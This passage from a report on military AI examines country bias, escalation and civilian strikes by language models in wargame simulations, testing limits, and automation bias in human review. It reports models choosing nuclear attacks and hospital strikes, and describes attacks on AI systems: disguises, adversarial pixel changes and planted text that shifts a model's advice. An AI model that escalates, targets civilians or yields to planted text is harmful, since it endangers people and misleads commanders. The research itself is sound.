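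Ruzic's case is hypothetical. He compares it to a Patriot missile battery shooting down a British Tornado in 2003, but the inquiry into that incident blamed identification logic, procedures and equipment, not a model trained on data. The danger is still plausible because Russia and Ukraine both use T-72s, and a model cannot distinguish one side's from the other's by shape alone. Position reports from friendly vehicles would normally show which tanks are friendly, but jamming can block them.

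A second model from another company should make fewer of the same mistakes if it was trained on different data. But language models are trained on much of the same public text, and tests suggest that some of their biases overlap.

### Leanings by country

*Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (Choi, Choi and Jang, 2026) used 722 UN Security Council records to test GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3-70B, Mistral-22B-Small and Qwen3-30B. These models are small or older, but they come from four developers. Across five tests, the models' outputs leaned towards opposition for China and Russia and towards support for Britain, France and the United States.

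In one test, each model voted on 66 failed draft resolutions as the representative of a permanent member of the UN Security Council, and the researchers compared its votes with the real ones. When representing Western members, the models were more supportive of the drafts than those members had been. In another test, the researchers took resolutions that had passed, told the models that a veto had blocked them, and asked who had cast it. The answers were concentrated on Russia. Choi and colleagues count this as bias because nobody vetoed those resolutions, but it is weaker evidence than the comparison with real votes, since a person forced to guess might also name a country that often uses its veto.

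*A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar exercise with 5,602 UN General Assembly votes from 1946 to 2012. All four models tended to disagree with East Germany, and all except Gemini disagreed with China and North Korea. This suggests political affinity but does not measure error, because the models were told to vote as a delegate and had no correct vote to match.

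Models' advice can also be biased. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 66,473 questions made by swapping the countries in 400 scenarios. The models often recommended less escalation and intervention to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain.

The order of countries was different on nuclear questions. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave 151 scenarios to eight newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They varied the country and the wording and asked each question five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the 76 crisis scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and about 10% for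 the United States, the lowest rate. A bias that a force measures on one kind of question may therefore not hold for another.

Jensen and colleagues do not call these differences bias, because they have no neutral answer to compare them with. Pakistan, for example, does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In a sample of answers the researchers read, a quarter of those advising China cited its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. Even so, a headquarters that used one model to play both sides of a wargame might see North Korea choose nuclear options three times as often as the United States in the same situation, and could easily mistake the model's tendency for a finding about North Korea.

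The results also varied with the model and the wording of the question. The share of crisis answers that included a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats, and no model recommended actual use in more than 2% of answers. When the researchers added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response, the rate rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT and GLM. It did not change significantly for the other five models.

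### Escalation, and whether a prompt can reduce it

Much of this work responds to *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In its simulations, one language model controlled eight invented nations for 14 days. Each day, every nation chose from 27 actions, and the researchers scored each choice from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack. They tested five models, with ten runs for each of three opening situations.

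All five models escalated at the start, and none reduced its escalation score significantly by the end. Even in the neutral opening, without an attack or invasion, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10.2 to 26.0. Rivera and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned this from research in international relations, which covers how conflicts escalate more than how they calm down, though they did not test this explanation.

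Their results also show how much penalties in training can matter. Nuclear attacks made up about 7% of the actions of GPT-4-Base, a version without the later training that rewards helpful answers and discourages harmful ones. The other four models had that training, and their rate never exceeded 0.21%. Penalties on harm may not explain the whole difference, because a base model is also worse at following instructions. All five models date from 2023 or earlier.

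In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran the neutral opening with a small model, Mistral-7B, to test whether an ordinary user could reduce escalation. They changed the temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely words, and separately added up to about 50 words to the prompt. Each score is an average of ten runs.

| Setting | Average escalation score | Change |
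|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, temperature 1.0 | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Summary of research on escalation added | about 5.9 | −8% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against enemy reactions | 4.61 | −28% |
| Instruction to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |

The last instruction also cut nuclear attacks from an average of 0.08 per nation per run to zero. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

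The experiment shows that some escalation came from careless set-up, but it is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. The researchers chose Mistral-7B as a hard test because they expected it to escalate more than the models in the 2024 study, but its starting score of 6.37 was below GPT-4's 9.78 in the neutral opening. Scores still rose during the 14 days, reaching 6.5 on the last day even with the de-escalation instruction.

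Lowering a model's temperature makes its answers vary less but does not by itself remove systematic bias. If the model's most likely recommendation is a blockade, a low temperature will make it recommend a blockade more consistently. Elbaum and Panter point out that the 2025 foreign-policy benchmark used a temperature of 0 and still found large differences between models.

A model with a lower escalation score is not necessarily more accurate. The scoring did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals, so a model that offered to negotiate with every invader would get a very good score. For a commander whose troops are under attack, that model would be biased against escalation.

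### Civilian targets and regional differences

It is easier to judge whether a model proposes unlawful targets than whether it escalates too much. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted the 2024 simulation to an air war between six unnamed nations. Drinkall ran GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 30 times each, ten times each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East, changing only the region. The 30 available actions included five strikes on civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and five on dual-use targets, such as a bridge or a power station.

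LLaMA-3.1 chose at least one civilian target in about two-thirds of its simulations and averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation. GPT-4o did so in about one-third, with an average of 1.50, and Gemini-2.5 in about one-sixth, with an average of 0.90. If every nation had picked three actions at random on each of the 14 turns, each simulation would have had 42 such strikes. The models leaned away from civilian targets, but any deliberate strike on a hospital full of patients is still a very serious failure.

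The region made no significant difference to the number of civilian strikes, but it had some effect on dual-use targets. Gemini-2.5 chose 1.82 times as many dual-use strikes in the Middle East as in the South China Sea. With only ten runs for each model in each region, the study could have missed smaller differences. Drinkall concludes that the model matters more than the region, and his numbers support this for the three models he tested.

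The strikes also became more harmful as the simulations went on. Drinkall used data from past attacks to estimate the casualties from each type of strike. The average for strikes on civilian and dual-use targets rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. He warns that half the available actions were military strikes, which may have encouraged aggression, so the comparison between models is more informative than the totals.

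### How an enemy can use a bias

Electronic warfare can invalidate a force's correction for a known bias. Suppose a recognition model detects 95% of vehicles on roads and 60% of those under trees, and the enemy's vehicles are split evenly between the two. The model detects 77.5% overall, so the staff divide its counts by 0.775. If the enemy then jams the drones over the roads, the staff receive only the woodland pictures. The model detects 60 of the 100 vehicles there, and the staff correct the count to 77. This is still 23 too low, because the divisor assumes that half the vehicles in the pictures are on roads.

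Jamming can also bias later versions of the model. If developers retrain it on the footage that the drones managed to send back, the new version will have few examples from the jammed areas. It may then be least accurate in the places that the enemy most wanted to hide.

An enemy can also exploit a systematic bias in ways that random errors do not allow. He might notice that lorries with pipes keep drawing fire, or capture a drone and test disguises on its onboard model until one works. He could then hide launchers under whatever the model classifies as farm equipment, and send out lorries with pipes so that the other side wastes missiles on them. Civilians who carry pipes would also be in danger. Because every copy of the model has the same weights, one successful disguise may work against the whole fleet. The average error rate from a trial is a poor guide here, since the enemy chooses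 which cases the model is given.

A decoy becomes more convincing if a transmitter beside it imitates a launcher unit's radio traffic. The camera and the radio receiver then appear to confirm each other, although the enemy controls what both receive. Small Wars Journal recommends testing targeting systems with spoofed sensors, imitated signatures and stale data before they enter service, but offers no measurements of how much any of these would increase bias.

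Language models may be vulnerable to a similar trick. In the nuclear benchmark, adding a few sentences about national survival and a nuclear strike changed DeepSeek's recommendations. An enemy who can plant false reports can write some of the text a model reads.

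## Why failures are hard to predict and to test for

A force that tests its launcher detector on enough lorries carrying pipes will discover that bias, because the error recurs. Other failures are harder to find. A model's output may vary at random between runs, a small change in the input may alter it, performance may drop suddenly instead of gradually, and systems that work on their own may fail when combined.

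### The same question asked twice

Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, asked five language models to advise the US president in an invented crisis with China over Taiwan. The models answered in their own words instead of choosing from a list. Each model answered the same prompt 20 times at a temperature of 1.0, the default, and the researchers compared all 190 pairs of answers. They ran this procedure 20 times per model.

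Their measure relies on BERTScore, which turns each token into a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context. For every token in one answer, it finds the closest token in the other, then combines the matches into a similarity score. Inconsistency is 1 minus that score, so identical texts get 0 and unrelated ones about 1. To interpret the values in between, the researchers altered some texts. Swapping words for synonyms produced an average inconsistency of 0.08, rearranging sentences 0.17, and changing the meaning while keeping the form 0.37. They took 0.25 or more as a sign that two answers differ in meaning.

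All five models' answers varied more than synonyms or rearranged sentences could explain. GPT-4 was the least consistent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent. The answers varied less when the prompt added a specific incident, in which a US ship misfires and causes Chinese casualties, perhaps because fewer responses then made sense. Lowering the temperature also reduced the variation, but even at 0.2 the OpenAI models' answers differed more than answers with the same meaning should.

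Two answers can have a high inconsistency score even when both are fairly cautious. Two GPT-4 answers with a score of 0.73 both recommended talks through the United Nations, but their orders for the fleet differed. One called for withdrawing a damaged destroyer and holding back further troops, while the other called for spending $200 million on automated defences and letting crews use flares and sound cannons against militia boats.

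Newer models still vary in their answers, although the best evidence comes from multiple-choice questions. In the nuclear benchmark, Jensen and colleagues put each question to a model five times, shuffling the options each time. All five answers matched on only 43% of the crisis questions, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of the crisis questions, the same model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. When the question was whether a country should seek nuclear weapons, all five answers matched 99% of the time.

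The 43% figure makes the answers look less consistent than they are. A model that gave its usual answer 85% of the time on every question would give it on all five runs only 44% of the time (0.85⁵). But at least four of that model's five answers would agree on about 84% of questions, and the benchmark's figure was 67%. The instability therefore probably varies by crisis, with answers nearly always the same for some and split almost evenly for others. An officer who asks only once cannot tell which kind of question she has asked.

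Consistency does not guarantee restraint either. Gemini was the most consistent model in the crisis scenarios and also recommended actual nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers. For DeepSeek, 78% of the nuclear answers came from questions where its runs disagreed, so a single run could make it look much more or much less aggressive than it usually is. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and experts might well disagree too. But officers who disagree usually find out, while someone who asks a model only once can't see that a second run might have given a different answer.

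Variation between runs matters even when the final answer is right. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) covers agents, models that carry out tasks through a series of actions. It separately measures whether an agent succeeds every time, takes similar steps and uses similar resources. Suppose an agent produces the same correct target list twice but checks the list of protected sites only on the first run. A tester who looks only at the results would pass both runs.

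### Small changes and sudden falls

Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of the randomness, but answers can still vary when two officers phrase the same question differently. Shrivastava and colleagues wrote 20 versions of their prompt with the same meaning and ran the OpenAI models at temperature 0. The answers varied about as much as when the same prompt ran repeatedly at a temperature of 0.2, except for GPT-4's, which varied less. Rewording therefore affects the answers, but less than the paper's abstract suggests.

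The researchers also changed the crisis, the countries and the model's role. Most models' responses then varied about as much as they did at a temperature of 0.6 to 0.8. This is weaker evidence of unreliability, as the researchers acknowledge, because a different crisis may warrant different advice.

Recognition models can be sensitive to changes that a person would not notice. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow et al., 2014) gives the standard explanation, which is that small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in the model's output. Suppose a detector correctly labels a launcher, scoring "launcher" 2.42 higher than "lorry", and that this lead is a weighted sum of the brightness of 1,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.003 or −0.003. If every pixel changes by one brightness level out of 256, each in the direction that reduces the lead, the lead falls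 by 3 and the label becomes "lorry".

If the same changes go in random directions, they mostly cancel out, and the lead typically moves by only about 0.1 (0.003 × √1,000). Thousands of tests with random noise would almost certainly miss the harmful pattern, but an enemy with a captured copy of the model could calculate it. Real networks are not simple sums, however, and such an attack is harder in the field than on a digital image because dust, compression and camera angle alter a painted pattern by far more than one brightness level.

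Performance can also fall suddenly because a task has many steps. If all 20 steps of a plan must be right, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time produces a correct plan 82% of the time. At 95% per step, this falls to 36%, and at 90% to 12%. Jamming that slightly lowers accuracy at each step can therefore make most plans wrong. In Li and colleagues' tests, WARBENCH scores also fell steeply once enough information was missing. Trials under light jamming would give little warning of such a fall.

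### Systems that fail together

In July 2025 two drone boats from different makers collided during a US Navy test off California. Reuters reported that while officials were trying to fix a software glitch, one boat stalled and the other hit its side and vaulted over the deck. TechCentral.ie's *Software glitches plague US Navy drone programme* (2025), a summary of the Reuters report, also mentions communication failures, human error and a need for better coordination between the boats' onboard systems and external software.

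The Navy had already had trouble that May, when more than a dozen of about 30 drone boats in a separate exercise stopped after failing to follow their instructions, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. The boats used Lattice, autonomy software from the US company Anduril. The stopped boats had rejected their inputs and idled automatically, and crews were towing them to shore until 9 a.m. the next day, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. In a follow-up report, four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was corrected immediately. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

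A dozen stopped boats are an obstacle for every other vessel nearby and would be easy targets in war, though stopping may be sensible for a single malfunctioning boat in open water. Neither the Journal's account, as Law in Action quotes it, nor Anduril's reply mentions jamming. They describe a control software failure and give no sign that a recognition model mislabelled anything.

Chomsky reports in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* that Anduril blamed a software fault for stopping the boats and said engineers had fixed it before testing resumed. The company argued that large exercises combine systems built on different assumptions and are the right place for such problems to appear. It says it runs thousands of tests a year and admits "we do fail … a lot". That is a fair defence of testing, but it would be easier to judge if Anduril published how many tests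 failed. In a Reuters report carried by LexisNexis, the company says its Altius drone has flown more than 2,000 hours but does not give the results. Reuters could not determine how many of the flights had failed.

The sociologist Charles Perrow offered a general theory of such accidents in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that serious accidents are rare but inevitable in systems with two properties. Their parts interact in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see, and they are tightly coupled, meaning that one event quickly triggers the next, leaving little chance for anyone to step in. He also argued that extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding more parts that interact.

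Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former US Army Ranger, applied this theory to weapons in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). He argued that the danger depends partly on how much damage a weapon can do before a person regains control. A person who makes a mistake may notice after one shot, but a flawed autonomous weapon may keep repeating its mistake, and so may every other weapon with the same software.

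Scharre's later book, *Army of None* (2018), recounts how a US Patriot missile battery shot down a Navy F/A-18 over Iraq in April 2003 and killed its pilot. The battery displayed a false track of an incoming ballistic missile, possibly because of interference between Patriot radars. An officer ordered the crew to make the launchers ready, but the system was in automatic mode, so it fired. The launch required the false track, the order and automatic mode together. Patriot followed programmed rules rather than using a trained model, but a trained model could have received the same false track.

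Other researchers reply that some organisations run complex, tightly coupled systems for decades with very few accidents. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts described US aircraft carriers, where crews check one another's work, train constantly and allow even the most junior sailor on deck to stop flight operations. Scharre himself points to the Navy's submarine safety programme. The Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, but has since lost none that the programme had certified.

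In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of US nuclear weapons. He found a series of close calls, some of which safety devices and backups had helped to cause, although the weapons had never detonated by accident, which seemed to favour the optimists.

Redundancy and discipline clearly reduce accidents, but the carrier's safety record does not transfer easily to AI under jamming. A carrier's crew rehearses the same landings repeatedly, and the hazards of the sea do not adapt to the crew's procedures as an enemy can. A backup satellite receiver protects against a broken receiver, but a jammer can block both at once. Much of the carrier's safety also comes from people who notice something odd and stop the operation, which nobody can do for a drone that has lost its link.

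### What a run of clean tests can prove

Suppose a drone's recognition model passes n trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean trials, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as 1%. For a force that strikes 13,000 targets, as US officials say theirs did in the war with Iran, 1% would be 130 errors. To lower that upper bound to one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 clean trials. A single failure in the 300 trials would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

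Independent trials are hard to get. If the 300 trials are 300 video frames from ten flights, and frames within a flight nearly always succeed or fail together, the testers really have about ten trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 26%. Such a test can be very misleading. The radio classifiers scored at least 99% on pieces of two short recordings, then often failed on a live receiver.

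The bound also counts every failure equally, so a system that misfiles one report in 100 has the same failure rate as one that picks the wrong building in one strike in 100. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most failures of AI agents are benign but some are catastrophic, a difference that average accuracy does not reveal.

Testers also have to choose which conditions to test. Suppose ten conditions matter, such as light, weather, terrain, camouflage, viewing angle and type of jammer, and each has three levels. That gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. At 20 flights a day, flying each combination once would take about eight years. Flying each one 300 times would take 17.7 million flights.

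Nobody tests every combination, because many faults depend on only one or two conditions, and fewer than 20 well-chosen flights can include every possible pair of levels. Testing pairs can miss a fault that needs three or more conditions together, such as dusk, a pipe on the lorry and strips missing from the picture.

A chatbot is even harder to test, because its users can type anything. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) criticise early demonstrations of all-purpose assistants that identify enemy units, analyse intelligence, draft plans and send commands to vehicles. They warn that unless it is clear which tasks developers have tested, operators will try the others. Research simulations also leave out much of war. Drinkall's air-war study, for example, did not simulate random events or uncertain information.

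Even a correct upper bound on the failure rate applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. Suppose a model fails 90% of the time under one rare combination of conditions and never otherwise. If that combination comes up in one trial in 1,000, the overall failure rate is 0.09%, and the model has a 76% chance of passing 300 trials without a failure. The testers then report a failure rate below 1%, which is correct for their mix of conditions. If the enemy finds the combination and creates it in half of all missions, the failure rate rises to 45%.

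More trials before the war would not have fixed this, because the enemy changed the conditions afterwards. Updating the model can also invalidate the bound. Chomsky reports that Anduril's engineers work beside Ukrainian units, deploying updates and checking improvements. Quick updates are probably the best response to new jammers, but they leave little time for hundreds of independent trials of each version.

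Arthur Holland Michel made a related argument for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in *Known Unknowns* (2021). He argued that harsh conditions or enemy action can corrupt battlefield data, which will always vary more than the sample developers use to build and test a system. A force can know that this will cause accidents without knowing when or in what form.

His earlier UNIDIR report, *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), separates technical predictability (how consistently a system performs) from operational predictability (how well people can anticipate its individual actions in the field). A drone might find 95% of the vehicles in every valley where testers fly it, yet its operator could not say which vehicle it will find first, because that depends on the traffic. Probasco and colleagues make a similar point about a coin, noting that many flips can establish that heads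 comes up half the time without revealing the next flip. Similarly, 30,000 trials could establish a drone's failure rate very precisely without showing whether tonight's flight will fail.

### What official testing covers

The Pentagon's independent testing office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), judges whether weapons work before troops receive them. It publishes an annual report on major systems such as the F-35 fighter and the Columbia-class submarine, along with an assessment of test ranges and equipment, according to NavyCRF's *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*. If the office classifies or restricts a report, the law requires it to send Congress an unclassified version at the same time, according to the Office of Senator Warren's *Final Letter on GAO review of DOTE* (2026).

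In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut 96 of its 126 authorised civilian posts and ended its contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. In his memo he projected savings of $300 million a year and promised more lethal, ready and efficient forces.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) breaks down the posts by area. Its figures total only 89 before the cuts, perhaps because they leave out some posts, but they also fall to 30 in June 2025.

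| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell 35%, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. GAO attributes the drop to several factors, so staff cuts may not explain all of it. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. As a result, troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

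AI-enabled weapons may be among the first to escape scrutiny, because the Pentagon often wants them quickly. In fiscal 2024, the year before the cuts, the testing office received $10.6 million to expand its oversight of a fast-track purchasing route that bypasses traditional steps, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). GAO now asks whether Congress needs to explicitly require oversight of fast-track and classified programmes. Much military AI is not part of a weapon programme. Officials reported 378 uses of AI across the department to GAO for its October 2026 review, and an office that tests major weapons would have little reason to examine a chatbot that drafts staff papers.

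There is even less public evidence from trials under jamming. The US Army's HX-2 trial in Lithuania reportedly included a jammer, but nobody has published its type or strength. Anduril says that its Altius and Ghost drones struggled early in the war in Ukraine, where electronic warfare reduced many drones' effective hit rates to between 10% and 15%. Those rates include drones that lost their radio link or satellite position, so they don't measure a recognition model's error rate. Anduril redesigned Ghost and says the new version, Ghost X, met performance standards in Ukraine and in US government electronic warfare tests. Its statement about the government tests doesn't include the number of flights, which is needed even for the 3/n rule.

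## How high tempo weakens human checking

Tests cannot find every error before a system enters service, so armed forces rely on people to catch the rest. How many they catch depends partly on how long they have. If R reviewers share N proposed targets an hour, the average time for each target, in minutes, is

t = 60R/N

Three reviewers who split 60 proposed targets an hour between them have three minutes for each, and only one minute if the rate rises to 180. If two people have to approve every target, these times halve to 90 seconds and 30 seconds. In practice the reviewers would have less time, because they also need to rest, answer the phone and deal with other things.

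### What a real check takes

To check the claim that a rocket launcher is standing at the road junction, the duty officer would open the video frame behind the label to confirm the source, read the time stamp to see how old it is, and look for evidence that does not depend on the same drone, such as a radar picture or a call to the patrol. Suppose the first two steps take half a minute each and the third takes two minutes. These figures and those in the next four paragraphs are invented. Three reviewers can just complete the whole check at 60 targets an hour, but at 180 they have time only to check the source and the time stamp.

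When time is short, reviewers are likely to skip independent confirmation first. It takes longest, often requires waiting for someone else to answer, and can be skipped without changing anything on the screen. It is also the step most likely to expose the error at the junction, because the video frame is genuine and recent and does seem to show a launcher.

Suppose that 5% of proposed targets are wrong, that a full check catches 90% of the errors, and that a check of source and date alone catches 30%. If reviewers have time for full checks at 60 targets an hour, they miss an average of 0.3 of the three errors each hour. If they have time to check only source and date at 180 targets an hour, they miss an average of 6.3 of the nine errors, 21 times as many for three times the number of targets.

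Average arrival rates also understate the pressure on reviewers when targets arrive in bursts. Three reviewers who each need three minutes per target can clear 60 an hour, which is just enough if 60 an hour arrive. If 20 extra targets arrive at once, the last of them waits about 20 minutes, and the backlog remains unless arrivals slow down. A mobile launcher may drive off during such a wait, so the reviewers have a strong reason to cut the checks short.

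Supporters of decision support systems reply that software can shorten the check itself. If it shows the source frame and its date beside every proposal, a full check in this example takes two minutes instead of three. At 60 targets an hour, the reviewers gain a minute per target to consider questions such as whether the road is full of refugees. This benefit depends on commanders keeping the rate down. With the software, three reviewers can fully check 90 targets an hour, but at 180 they would still have only half the time they need. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, the US military is adopting AI to make decisions faster, partly because it fears falling behind China. It may well use the time saved to process more targets.

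Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Requiring a person to approve every strike does not guarantee that person access to the evidence or a minimum time to decide.

### Experiments on automation bias

People with a faulty automated aid may miss a problem because the aid did not report it, or follow a wrong instruction despite better evidence available to them. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both errors in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), using 80 students who monitored gauges in a simulated flight. Students without an aid responded to 97% of the events they were supposed to notice, while students with one responded to only 59% of the events it failed to announce.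 When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it 65% of the time, although they had learned that the gauges were always right.

Professionals make these mistakes too. In a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 25 airline pilots flew a simulator that displayed a false engine-fire warning. Nearly all who received the warning shut down the engine, although no other instrument indicated a fire. Many later remembered signs of a fire that the simulator had never shown.

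A more accurate machine can make its reviewers less alert, because they rarely find anything wrong. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) demonstrated a similar effect in people looking for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

If the same rates applied to 1,000 proposed targets, reviewers would miss 35 errors (7%) when 500 targets were wrong and three (30%) when ten were wrong. The more accurate machine still leaves far fewer uncaught errors, but reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors. A force that measures its reviewers' skill in an exercise full of planted errors will therefore overestimate how well they will catch errors in the field.

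Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey (2022) tested the effect of time pressure in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. Participants searched X-ray pictures of luggage, with either 9 or 4.5 seconds for each. Some worked alone, and others had software of high or low reliability. When the software gave its advice first, time pressure hurt the performance of both those who had the software and those who worked alone. When participants examined the picture before seeing the advice, time pressure hurt only those who worked alone.

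The order of the steps therefore matters. The duty officer might do better if she looked at the frame before seeing the software's "launcher" label, though this would be hard to arrange in a system that finds its targets by labelling frames. In both versions of the experiment, a person and the software together mostly did worse than the software alone. People must have overruled correct results often enough to outweigh the errors they corrected. This is evidence against assuming that a human check always makes a system safer, although the luggage screeners might have had more errors to correct if an enemy had been corrupting their images.

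Recent experiments with chatbots have found similar overreliance. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School (2026) gave reasoning puzzles to 1,372 people, let many of them consult a chatbot, and secretly controlled whether its answers were right. Accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without a chatbot when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Time pressure changed overall performance but did not remove this pattern. People who follow a wrong answer have not necessarily recognised it as wrong, although Defense One (2026) reports that users rely on AI even when they know it is wrong.

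Chatbots can also make people more confident in a mistaken idea. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) describes a February paper from Princeton in which a popular chatbot's normal replies made users more confident but brought them no closer to the truth. Showing users only evidence that agreed with them had much the same effect.

Some people trust AI too little. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants could change their answers after seeing a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among people with a little knowledge, then levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course could therefore make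 a sceptic trust the software too much.

Seeing a machine make mistakes also makes people distrust it. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even when it forecast better than a human. In the earlier example of the civilian road, only 9 of the model's 108 "launcher" labels were right. An officer who had checked 20 false labels that evening might dismiss the next one even if it marked a real launcher.

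Most participants in these experiments were students or members of the public, and none was choosing targets in a war. Military training might make officers more careful, but fatigue, fear and pressure from superiors might make them less so. Defense One quotes a warning that AI can discourage experienced analysts from using the intuition they need to spot rare exceptions.

### Patriot and Lavender

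On 23 March 2003, a US Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado mentioned earlier as it returned from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, Patriot classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile because its criteria for such missiles were too broad. The Tornado's identification equipment was not working, and the battery lacked the communications that would have given it a wider picture of the airspace.

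The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had little practice at identifying false alarms. The board concluded that if they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Ten days later another battery shot down the Navy F/A-18 described earlier. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended giving operators more control over Patriot because it ran largely automatically and they had learned to trust its software. Patriot followed programmed rules, but its crew was in much the same position as someone who has a minute to question an AI model's label.

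The best-known reports of people rushing their checks of AI recommendations come from Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published the testimony of six intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that used AI to list Palestinian men it linked to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, as many as 37,000 at one point. The officers said the army approved Lavender for wide use after a check of a sample found it was right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the men were on it by mistake.

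One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day and had "zero added-value as a human" apart from his stamp of approval. Nobody can find independent confirmation in 20 seconds, so these checks probably left most of the mistaken 10% in place. Another officer defended the practice. He said there was no time in war to investigate every low-ranking militant thoroughly, and he was willing to accept the system's margin of error.

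The Israeli military denies using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It describes the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and says its rules require analysts to examine every target independently. The officers are anonymous, so outsiders cannot easily check their accounts. But their testimony could be true even if the military has this rule, because the rule does not ensure that analysts have time to follow it.

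Reviewers can also lack evidence against a target. A review by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank, found this problem in the Gospel, an Israeli system that recommends buildings and equipment to strike. The system had data on targets but not on non-targets, because the military had discarded intelligence that analysts had examined and rejected. A reviewer searching such a system for a reason to reject a proposal may find none, even with ample time.

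### The false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. That September, Lillis and Cohen revealed in a CNN report that the claim was false and had come from a chatbot.

An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The intelligence came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. The chatbot combined open-source material with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo.

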